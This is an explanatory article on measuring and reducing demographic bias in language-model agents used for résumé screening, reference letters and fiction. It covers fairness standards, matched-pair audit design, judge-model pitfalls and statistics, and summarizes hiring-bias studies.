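# Bias in language-model agents used for workplace and creative tasks: measuring it, tracing it and reducing it

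## What counts as bias when a language model does a job

Bias in a language-model agent is a systematic difference in how the agent treats, describes or serves people according to gender, race, age or another demographic trait. A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train it further on example answers and people's ratings to work as an assistant. An agent is a language model set up not only to answer questions but to carry out a task by making decisions, using tools or working through several steps.

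Some definitions of an agent are stricter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reserves the word for systems that run a loop: the model plans, the surrounding software turns its output into actions and feeds the results back, and the model adjusts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes much the same arrangement as a model with tools such as memory and a web browser, plus the code that joins them. A résumé screener that reads one file and returns a yes or a no has no loop, but it still decides something about a person, which matters more for the study of bias. An agent also doesn't have to work alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, and a recruiter may well review a ranking before anyone gets a call.

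The work in question falls into four kinds:

- screening and ranking people, such as job applicants or would-be tenants
- drafting documents about people, such as reference letters and résumés
- writing fiction, including inventing characters whom the user has not described
- acting for a user whose identity the agent knows or guesses

Use of these tools at work is common but takes up a small share of work hours. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* gives a lower figure for the same month, 40.5% of employed respondents, perhaps because it covers only generative AI. It estimates that 5.3% of all work hours were spent using the technology. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does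 Generative AI Do?*, found that workers in many occupations used it, but in most of these occupations fewer than half did. In Gallup's second-quarter survey, writing and editing was the most common use, reported by 51% of workplace users (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*).

Hiring is different because many people encounter AI systems without having chosen to use them. Ninety percent of US employers use AI tools to sort and rank job seekers, according to *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). That figure covers screening tools of every kind, not just language models.

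### The people judged, the groups depicted and the users served

Suppose an agent ranks two applicants for a bookkeeping job whose résumés are identical except for the names, Emily and Lakisha. If Emily gets the interview because of her name, that is allocation bias, which is a difference in who gets something, such as an interview, a score or a salary figure.

Suppose a user asks for ten office comedies, and in every one the engineer is a man and the receptionist is a woman. This is portrayal bias, a difference in how the model's writing depicts groups. It can occur without anyone losing a job. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) divides the harmful kinds of portrayal into stereotyping (portraying members of a group as all alike and unlike everyone else), demeaning (portraying the group as lesser or deviant) and erasure (implying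 that the group does not exist or that its differences from others do not matter). Its definition of stereotyping includes flattery, such as the "model minority" myth. So a tester who searches only for insults will miss a batch of reference letters in which the model praises every Asian candidate as diligent and writes little else about them.

A model can also be less useful to some groups of users than to others, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls a quality-of-service harm. For example, two users might ask for help with the same cover letter, and the one who writes more fluent English gets a better letter. To measure this harm, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests for writing help in Chinese, had a model translate each into English at several levels of fluency, and ran 5,000 of the resulting prompts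 through 34 models. The models mostly did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did mirror weak organization and limited vocabulary. Each one-point rise in an aspect of the prompt's fluency, on a four-point scale, went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the answer, on a five-point scale. These differences are small, but a weak writer is often weak in several aspects at once. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.55).

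*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, found no such gap in service to users. The researchers replayed requests to ChatGPT with different user names attached and saw no statistically significant difference in accuracy or clarity by gender or race. The two results are compatible because users also differ in writing style, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names cannot capture those differences.

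One piece of text can raise all of these questions together. Eloundou and colleagues imagine a user named Lakisha who asks a chatbot for a reference letter for Emily, who wants a job at Harvard. The letter may serve Lakisha well or badly, it may help or hurt Emily's chances, and it slightly affects how people picture academics. Researchers have often used one of these effects as a proxy for another. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 30 that gave unfair allocation as a motive and only four that proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the rest measured stereotypes and assumed that lost jobs would follow, which may be true but needs to be tested.

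### Three standards of fairness

Researchers who find a difference must still decide whether it is wrong. Blodgett and colleagues call the analysis of bias "an inherently normative process", meaning that it always rests on some view of how a system ought to behave. Researchers hold three conflicting views of this.

Under the **identical treatment** view, a person's gender or race should not change what the agent does. If only the name on a résumé changes, the decision should stay the same. The best argument for this view is that an applicant can reasonably object to being marked down because of a group average, even an accurate one. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, point out that older adults are more likely, on average, to have trouble hearing, but that this does not justify guessing which of two particular people misheard.

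The standard also allows a test that doesn't depend on agreeing how many women ought to get promotions. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) gave 20 models pairs of files and asked them to choose one person for a promotion, a loan or some other benefit. Each pair came up twice, with the genders swapped, so a model that ignored gender would pick women half the time. The models picked women in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions, which shows that the gender labels affected their choices.

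**Equal outcomes.** An agent meets this standard if groups get jobs, loans or places at similar rates. Its defenders rightly point out that changing only the name on a résumé leaves everything else fixed, including the schools, addresses and career gaps that differ between groups in real life. An agent can therefore pass every name-swap test and still reject most of a group. Stanford HAI researchers followed 4 million real applications to 1,700 job postings, screened by one vendor's tool. They applied a US regulator's rule of thumb, which flags a job when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most-selected group's. About 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to jobs where their own group's rate fell below that threshold. The shortfall disappeared when the researchers pooled all the jobs. Critics of the standard note that such rates don't show how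 far applicants' qualifications differed.

**Fidelity to real differences.** Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that ignoring group membership is sometimes a mistake. Their examples include Google's Gemini producing racially diverse Nazis and recommending Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. One of their test questions concerns a shop that bans headwear at work. US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the shop may ban baseball caps but ordinarily not hijabs. A model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong. They also reviewed 37 existing fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and judged that 32 of them rest on the idea that any difference between groups is a fault.

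However, their standard covers both factual and value-based questions, as their own sorting of the questions shows. For example, which groups the military draft covers is a factual question, but whether anyone should make a special effort to recruit more Black university teachers depends on values. Their test counts "yes" as the correct answer to the recruitment question if Black Americans are underrepresented in the occupation. Someone who favors identical treatment could answer "no" without getting any facts wrong. On value-based questions, the fidelity standard comes close to the equal-outcomes standard.

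Models do badly on these value-based questions. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is because models fall back on equal treatment as the easier answer, even though they can often recognize a relevant difference. They had models first decide whether group membership mattered and then answer the question. This two-step method beat every alternative they tried in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, which fits their explanation but does not show that the answers marked correct are right.

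### A hiring case and a fiction case

For example, a warehouse might require five years of unbroken experience. Of the 100 men and 100 women who apply, the agent passes the 50 men and 30 women who meet the requirement. Six of the women it rejects have five years of experience but took maternity leave partway through.

Under identical treatment there is nothing to correct, since a man's name on any of those files would have brought the same answer. Someone who cares about fidelity would only reinstate the six women, bringing the total to 36, because the rule isn't meant to catch gaps for maternity leave. Someone who cares about outcomes would say the employer ought to ask whether the job needs five years at all, because 36 is 72% of 50, still under the four-fifths line.

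If it does, closing the gap means passing 14 women without the experience, turning away 14 men who have it, or some mixture of the two. Part of this conflict is arithmetic, as Rozado notes. When groups differ in the share who qualify, a screen that makes mistakes cannot have equal error rates for them on every measure. If it passes the same share of unqualified people in each group, and the same share of those it passes are qualified, then the share of qualified people it misses must differ between groups.

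Suppose a user asks an agent for 100 short stories about a nurse, without specifying the nurse's gender, in a country where 90% of nurses are women. The agent makes 90 of the nurses women. That is right by the fidelity standard, under which making all 100 women would be biased. By the equal-outcomes standard, 90 is 40 too many. The best argument for the equal-outcomes standard is that stories do more than record who does a job. Blodgett and colleagues draw on research outside computing which holds that literature and news media pass on stereotypes and help to justify the treatment of the people stereotyped. The identical-treatment standard is hard to apply to this request because it contains no trait to swap. It applies once the user specifies a trait such as gender. An evaluator can then request stories about a male nurse and a female nurse, and compare how competent each nurse is and what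 sort of plot each one gets.

What counts as bias also depends on a story's setting. In a story about the German army in 1943, almost everyone would want the characters to be historically accurate. When a story is set nowhere in particular, Wang and colleagues consider the request underspecified, because the user hasn't said whether the characters should match the world as it is or as it should be. They favour letting the user choose, as some translation software does when a Turkish sentence about a doctor could mean "he" or "she".

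None of the three standards looks right for every task. The case for identical treatment is strongest when an agent judges individuals and the trait is irrelevant to the job, but even then somebody should monitor outcomes by group. Rozado, who is wary of preferential treatment, recommends both hiding gender and ethnicity from the model and monitoring group outcomes. The case for fidelity is much stronger in fiction and in questions of law or history. A tester must choose a standard, because the same output can pass under one and fail under another.

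### Where the tests come from

The usual test for allocation bias in a model derives from an experiment on human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés very white-sounding names and half very African American-sounding names, then counted the calls inviting applicants to interview. Résumés with white names got 50% more calls, about one for every 10 sent, compared with one for every 15 with African American names. Stronger résumés got 30% more calls than weaker ones when they had white names, but the gain was much smaller when they had African American names.

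Earlier researchers had sent pairs of real people to interviews, but no two people differ only in race, and the actors knew what the study was for. Using invented applicants on paper removed both problems. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés at random, so a gap in calls could come only from the names. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each one suggested. They dropped names such as Jerome, which the records marked as distinctively African American but many people did not hear that way. They also used the education of the mothers who chose the names to check whether the names might be signalling social class, and found little sign of it.

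Researchers can control a bias test more tightly with a language model than with an employer. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice under two names, but a model that keeps no memory between requests can read it any number of times. Researchers can therefore use a matched pair, which is two inputs that differ only in a person's demographic trait or the signal of it, or the two outputs those inputs produce. They also need to run each input more than once, because a model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

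Another line of testing grew out of question answering. Parrish and colleagues wrote BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions based on stereotypes documented elsewhere. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old are at a book club, and the model has to say who was forgetful. Without more information, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A second version adds a sentence that gives the answer, sometimes against the stereotype, to test whether the model follows the evidence. Models from 2021 often guessed according to the stereotype when they had no evidence. When they had evidence, they were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate if the correct answer fitted the stereotype.

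Later models mostly do very well on this format. Wang and colleagues tested two 2024 models, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, on BBQ and a similar test of yes-or-no decisions, and both scored between 0.95 and 1, where 1 is perfect. But the same models seldom scored above 0.75 on the questions about real group differences. High scores on multiple-choice questions are also a poor guide to bias in open-ended work. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of the paired answers they compared across random English requests, but for requests to write a story, the rate for the oldest model they tested, GPT-3.5-turbo, was above 2%.

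## Designing a test that resembles real use

The evidence so far suggests that short benchmark questions, though cheap to run and easy to mark, don't show which model will behave best at work. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared what they call "trick tests" with evaluations of realistic use and tangible effects (RUTEd, pronounced "rooted"). One trick test measured whether a model assigned a higher probability to a male or a female word after a phrase such as "accountant is". In the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, profiles of imaginary product users, and short passages for people learning English. The researchers covered 40 occupations and applied the same formulas to both kinds of test.

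Among the three sizes of the Llama 2 model, the middle one looked least biased on all three trick tests. On the realistic tasks, it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. The realistic tasks also disagreed with one another. Lum and colleagues tested only seven models, all now old, for one kind of bias, so they can't rule out that some short tests are informative. But *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used bias evaluations also rank the same models differently. Even a good score on one realistic task, such as writing bedtime stories, is therefore a poor reason to trust a model with another, such as writing reference letters.

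It is safer to test the task that users actually give the agent. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew on interviews with several companies that use language models in hiring. They modelled a system that ranks résumés against a job posting and then summarizes the best matches for a recruiter. They tested both steps, neither of which a yes-or-no question about a single applicant would have covered.

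### Writing the base input

The base input is the résumé, request or other file before the tester adds any trait. It should contain whatever the live prompt contains, including details about the company, since these can change how much bias appears. It must not already reveal the trait. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used 300 real résumés from which people had removed the names and anything else that hinted at gender.

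Invented résumés avoid that work and raise fewer privacy problems, but they tend to resemble one another. Seshadri and colleagues used both kinds. When they changed only the line spacing, invented résumés dropped off the shortlist almost twice as often as real ones (28% versus 15%), probably because the invented ones had more uniform formatting.

The test should use borderline applicants, who could plausibly pass or fail. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, wrote a résumé for a software engineer and then removed three of the required qualifications. One model, MiniMax-M3, gave the weaker version a lower average score (59.5, down from 72.0) but still shortlisted it every time. If missing qualifications can't change a decision, a name is unlikely to, so a tester learns more from borderline cases. Removing qualifications also shows whether the agent takes them into account,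 which matters because an agent that ignored both names and qualifications would pass a bias test but be useless for hiring.

### Choosing the demographic signal

Names are the traditional way to signal a demographic trait. They appear on real résumés and don't reveal the test. However, a name can also suggest social class or nationality, so JobFair instead added a line reading "Gender: Male" or "Gender: Female". An explicit line makes the trait clear, but few applicants write one. Other options are dialect, earlier conversations with the user, and details such as clubs and awards.

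The way a test signals race or gender can reverse its result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice. They signalled race and gender through names, earlier conversations and explicit statements, and also signalled race through dialect. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals of race gave clearly opposite answers about which group did better. A tester using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time, and about the gender gap 23% of the time. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority may be wrong.

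Part of the explanation is that models often don't infer a user's race from cues such as names. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit statement, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. A test that uses names may therefore find no bias only because the model didn't link the names to race. But a model can treat people differently without inferring their race. OLMo2-7B never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet its answers shifted with dialect more than any other model's did.

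How a prompt conveys the user's identity also affects refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that, on prompts Gemma-3-12B sometimes refused and sometimes answered, the model refused much more often when the prompt stated the user's identity than when dialect implied it.

It is usually best to test the signal that the agent will meet in use and at least one other, and to report the results for each separately. A résumé test, for example, could use names alone and then names with clubs and awards. Seshadri and colleagues found that adding these details made models more likely to drop a shortlisted résumé when its signals changed. The increase averaged 16 percentage points for changes from White to Black, but only 3 points for changes from Black to White.

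### Making matched pairs

To make a matched pair, the tester copies the base input and changes only the signal and any pronouns that depend on it. With more than two groups, the result is a matched set. Every base input should appear equally often with every group.

Flaws in a test's design can easily look like bias in the model. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. In a side experiment on how the instructions were worded, their schedule accidentally gave Black names to weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.39 for applications with White names. One of the new wordings seemed to make the models mark Black applicants down by 0.32 points, but the effect shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared equivalent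 applications.

A test also needs control pairs, which differ in something irrelevant to both the task and the trait being tested. When Seshadri and colleagues swapped names between groups, an average of 46% of the résumés in a top five fell out of it. Swapping names within a group had a very similar effect, and with one model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five. The 46% figure is therefore not evidence of discrimination by itself. Rankings this unstable still harm applicants, but they need a different remedy from racial bias. To find racial bias, the tester has to check whether the changes consistently favour one group.

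The two versions in a matched pair should normally go to the model in separate requests. When Vohra and Ravikiran put four applications in one request, identical except for names suggesting different races, the models gave all four the same rank every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what the request was for, the models described 89% of such sets as tests of fairness or bias. Ties between nearly identical applications are weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants.

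To test ranking, Vohra and Ravikiran instead gave the models sets of four applications of different quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. The models said unprompted that they were looking at a bias test only 2% of the time. When asked to choose from a list of possible purposes, they chose "fairness test" for 70% of these sets, but also for 74% of sets with no racial difference, so the question itself evidently prompted that answer.

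### Running repeats

Running each input more than once is worthwhile even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because answers can still vary. Roy and colleagues ran each résumé 20 times, while Seshadri and colleagues generated each summary five times. Repeats show how much of a difference comes from the model's own inconsistency. They can't replace varied inputs, because running 20 résumés 500 times each gives 10,000 answers about only 20 applicants.

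Varying the instructions slightly also helps show whether a result depends on one phrase. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions in two ways and found no detectable difference in hiring, but they tested only ratings and rankings of short files.

### Scoring decisions

An agent can answer yes or no, give a score, or compare several people. Each format has drawbacks:

- **Yes or no** matches many real decisions, but it can hide differences between applicants who fall on the same side of the line.
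- **A numerical score** reveals smaller differences. In the experiments by Roy and colleagues, scores from 0 to 100 responded most reliably to added or missing qualifications. But the score that best separated a model's own acceptances from its rejections ranged from 53 to 73, so a five-point gap in scores might change many decisions or none.
- **A side-by-side comparison** forces a choice, but the order of the candidates affects it. Two of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested tended to choose the weaker résumé when it came second. Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite pull: the first applicant on a list of four gained about a tenth of a place.

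If the live agent compares options, the test has to as well, with the options shown in every order equally often. Otherwise, scoring each version separately is simpler. JobFair asked models for individual scores, then used those scores to rank the male, female and neutral versions. Models almost never refused to give a score, whereas they often refuse to choose between groups. The neutral version helps show whether a model favours women, penalizes men or does both.

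### BiasLab's two-way questions

Some testers ask a model directly what it thinks of a group, but models may agree or disagree with almost anything, depending on the wording. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, first released in January 2026) presents a tool that addresses this with dual framing, which puts each claim to the model in both directions. One prompt states that male managers tend to be more effective than female managers, and the other swaps the two groups.

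The model's answers run from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2). BiasLab reverses the sign of the answers to the second claim, so that a positive number always means the answer favours the same group, and then averages all the answers. Guey and colleagues put six workplace topics to ten models in 12 languages, with 30 runs in each direction, and collected 43,200 responses. They also randomly varied the introductory and closing instructions.

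On managers, GPT-5.2 scored −2.00 on the first claim and, after the sign change, +0.98 on the second. The average is −0.51, a modest lean towards women. Under the scoring rule used by Guey and colleagues, +0.98 means the model disagreed that women are more effective, so it rejected both claims, the first more firmly. They instead interpret the scores as rejecting the claim about men and partly endorsing the claim about women. A tester who asked only the first question would have seen a strong bias against men, and one who asked only the second might have seen a mild bias against women.

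The method also detects a model that agrees with everything. Llama 4 Maverick tended to agree with both the claim that a five-day week is better for organizations than a four-day week and the reverse.

BiasLab is useful for checking whether a stated preference stays the same when the prompt is reworded. It doesn't solve the problem that Lum and colleagues raised, because these prompts don't include job applicants. A model that rejects both claims about managers might still rank managers unfairly.

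### Using a model as the judge

Letters and stories don't come with scores, and having people read thousands of them is expensive. Testers often use a judge model instead, a language model that scores or compares another model's outputs. Judge models have biases too, which can create a false gap between groups in the results or hide a real one.

*CogBias* (2026) reports that 30% to 66% of choices by three models depended on the order of the options. The direction of this bias varies between judges. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), DeepSeek and Qwen leaned towards the second answer, while Nemotron leaned towards the first.

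Running each comparison in both orders corrects for the effect of order. Suppose a judge puts one letter ahead by 3 points when it comes first and by 1 point when it comes second. The judge prefers that letter by 2 points, and coming first adds 1 point. Randomizing the order takes half as many judgments and balances the effect over many comparisons, but it can't correct any single verdict.

Scoring one text at a time doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favour scores at particular places in the list of options. Shuffling the list a few times reduced the resulting error for most models.

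Studies disagree on whether LLM judges do better when they score answers separately or compare them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), separate scores tied on 60% of 7,000 pairs, while direct comparison tied on only 4%. Where separate scores had tied but one answer was better, direct comparison picked the better one 78.5% of the time. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that separate scoring cost less and tended to work better. The results probably differ because the second study averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, instead of using the judge's single chosen score. This produces finer scores and fewer ties. Testers who can get those probabilities should probably start with separate scores.

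Judges also tend to favour longer answers, as Guey and colleagues note. If an agent writes longer letters for men, a judge may rate those letters higher for that reason alone. The extra length may itself help men, so a tester should report length for each group and then check whether the gap in scores remains among letters of similar length.

A judge model may give higher ratings to phrasing that resembles its own, so it should come from a different model family than the agent. Names in the text may also affect its ratings. Replacing names and pronouns with neutral labels prevents this, but doesn't work when the test measures how the text portrays gender or race.

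These precautions don't show whether the judge is measuring the right thing, so people also need to score a sample. Seshadri and colleagues had hiring staff compare summaries to check that their automatic measures picked up differences that mattered to readers. Using a second model as a judge costs less but is a weaker check, because both models can make the same mistake. They can also disagree about whether a remedy worked. Guey and colleagues used a judge to sort answers into categories, and a second judge agreed with it on 96% of 600 answers. Separately, they found that a fault in their scoring had changed about 5% of all responses from disagreement to neutrality. The affected responses were in Russian, Arabic, Bengali and French. They corrected the fault, but a tester who read only the English answers would have missed it.

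### Measuring the gap and its uncertainty

Two numbers summarize how decisions differ between groups. The **parity gap** is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of a given outcome. The **impact ratio** is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. New York City requires the impact ratio in bias audits of automated hiring tools.

Suppose an agent selects 18 of 20 men and 11 of 20 women. The rates are 0.90 and 0.55, so the parity gap is 0.35 and women's impact ratio is 0.61, well under the four-fifths line. If these are 40 separate applicants, the usual formula for the uncertainty in the gap is:

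standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 20) ≈ 0.13

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.60. A difference is likely, but it could be modest or very large. The 95% interval for the impact ratio is about 0.40 to 0.93, so the agent might satisfy the four-fifths rule.

Smaller gaps require far more data. Suppose the true rates are 51% and 49%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of separate cases needed in each group is:

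7.85 × (0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number of cases.

Matched pairs can reduce this number because both versions share the same strengths and weaknesses. Only pairs where the decisions differ provide evidence of a gap. If the agent favours the man in 6% of pairs and the woman in 4%, the gap is still 2 points, but the decisions differ in only 10% of pairs. The calculation becomes 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 2,000 pairs. If the decisions differed in half the pairs, as they would if they were unrelated, the tester would need about 9,800 pairs, and matching would not reduce the number. These figures assume that each pair comes from a different base input.

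Comparing more groups makes a large parity gap more likely by chance. Suppose an agent selects half of all applicants regardless of group, and a tester tries 100 from each group. The gap between the highest and lowest selection rates will average about 6 percentage points with two groups and about 13 with six.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) made this mistake in an early draft of *AgentFairBench*. They compared the spread in scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt, found a ratio of about 2.4, and concluded that there was substantial bias. They later proved that normally distributed noise alone would produce a ratio of about 2.25.

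One way to test whether a difference between groups could be chance is to shuffle the group labels within each matched set thousands of times, recalculating the spread between the groups' average scores each time. If shuffled labels often produce a spread as large as the real one, the result could easily be chance. This test can find gaps that the four-fifths rule misses. In JobFair, it flagged every combination of model and industry that failed the rule, and some that passed it.

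When a test finds no bias, researchers should report how large a bias it could have missed. They can check this by planting a known bias in the results and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 and recovered 0.48, but when they planted 0.05 they couldn't distinguish it from zero. They wanted to know whether models penalize minority applicants in rankings by as much as 0.067 of a place, the largest such penalty in an earlier study of charitable aid. Their first hiring test could reliably detect only effects of about 0.25 of a place or more. After adding 12,000 placements of applicants in rankings, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052. They didn't extend the lending and triage tests, which were too small to rule out a penalty of 0.067.

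## Testing decisions about people: screening, scoring and ranking

A model-based screening system usually processes applications in stages. When a job attracts thousands of résumés, the system first retrieves the ones that best match the job description. A language model then summarizes or scores each one, and the system ranks the strongest for a recruiter. An employer may use only some of these stages.

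Retrieval often relies on an embedding model, a language model that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares each résumé's list with the job description's, usually by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. It then keeps the closest matches. This stage produces no reasons or comments, so a tester can only look at which résumés were selected.

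A tester can run a matched-pair test at any stage by swapping the name on a résumé and checking whether the system still retrieves it and whether its summary, score or rank changes. The whole pipeline needs a test too, because small gaps multiply across stages. Suppose women pass each of three stages at 90% of men's rate. Each stage is above the four-fifths threshold, but women get through all three at only 73% of men's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is below it.

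### Retrieving résumés

The strongest evidence of bias in favour of white applicants comes from retrieval. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a 2024 University of Washington simulation that used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. The researchers added first names typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men to each résumé, always with the surname Williams. Three embedding models matched the résumés to the jobs, and the researchers examined the top 10% of matches for each job. Testing three models on nine occupations gave them 27 tests for race and 27 for gender.

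White-associated names came out ahead in 85.1% of the race tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names came out ahead in 51.9% of the gender tests and women's in 11.1%. White men did better than Black men in every test that compared them directly. These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't show what share of the places went to white applicants or how large the gaps were.

### Scoring applicants one at a time

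Models that score résumés tend to favor women. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) describes a test in which An, Huang and colleagues created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills. They chose names to signal race and gender, and asked five models for scores from 0 to 100. All five, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave women higher scores than men. Most gave Black men lower scores than white men. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more, white women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less.

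These gaps are less than half a point, but they matter near a cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. The bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo would then raise a Black woman's chance of passing by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4.

A tester who compared Black and white applicants without separating men from women would have missed most of this. With equal numbers of men and women, the average scores for the two races differ by only about 0.07 points, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men.

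*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) used applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district, which reduces the risk that fictitious résumés may not resemble real ones. The researchers changed only the names and pronouns in the applications. According to a Knowledge at Wharton summary, 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women and people of color slightly higher than white men, often by a few percentage points. The pattern held when the researchers described the district as mostly white, reworded the prompt or left out the interview transcripts. They also tried the impact ratio, but the results were too imprecise for firm conclusions.

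*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) covers the widest range of model release dates, with 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. The researchers matched invented applicants to about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and asked each model to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white.

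GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Two of those nine results could be due to chance, given the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either trait.

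Most of these gaps are far too small to breach the four-fifths line. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which passed only 25% of applicants and favoured women by 5.8 points. That works out to about 28% of women and 22% of men, so the impact ratio for men is roughly 0.79. The same gap in a model that passed 91% of applicants, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, would give a ratio of about 0.94. So a tester should report selection rates along with the gap.

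### Comparing applicants side by side

Comparing candidates directly can reveal a preference that barely shows when they are scored separately. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The test covered 70 occupations and presented each pair of CVs twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women overall. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%.

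Rozado then replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", using each label equally often for men and women. The preference for women disappeared, which is good evidence that the names had caused it. The labels also had a small effect. When A always stood for the man, models chose A 52.3% of the time.

The same models showed almost no gender gap when they rated each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model's gap was statistically significant. This is probably because similar CVs often tie on such a short scale. An employer who scores applicants separately would therefore see less of this bias than one who asks a model to pick between finalists. Rozado points out that finalists usually have similar qualifications, as the CVs in the experiment did.

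Position in the prompt mattered more than gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 favoured whoever came first. But some of the models that Roy and colleagues tested tended to choose the second résumé, and Vohra and Ravikiran found only a small advantage in coming first. Position probably matters most when candidates are hard to tell apart, although the studies also differ in their models and instructions.

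Long lists may make the problem worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), a study of how models choose among many options, found that most models' choices clustered near the start of lists with as many as 160 entries. When the researchers reversed the numbering, so that early options had the highest numbers, the results suggested that the main cause was the order of the options rather than a preference for particular numbers. The study did not test hiring, but an agent that ranks a long list of résumés in one prompt could easily have the same problem.

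Order effects can also turn into demographic bias. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, people with early surnames gain an advantage, and surnames differ between ethnic groups. If the list follows the retrieval ranking, applicants the embedding model ranked higher because of their names could benefit again at the next stage. A tester who shuffles every list will measure the effect of names accurately but miss the advantage from list position, so it is worth running one test with the live system's ordering.

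### Why the results conflict

The type of model is the most obvious difference. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, while the other experiments used models trained to follow instructions. An and colleagues suggest that developers' attempts to remove bias may have overcompensated, and Gao and colleagues make a similar argument. This is plausible, but none of these experiments compared the same model before and after such training. Rozado leaves the cause open.

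The 85.1% figure may not reflect race alone, because the choice of names may also have contributed to it. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. An embedding model might favour a name because it is common, and Rozado notes that Wilson and Caliskan did find an effect of name frequency.

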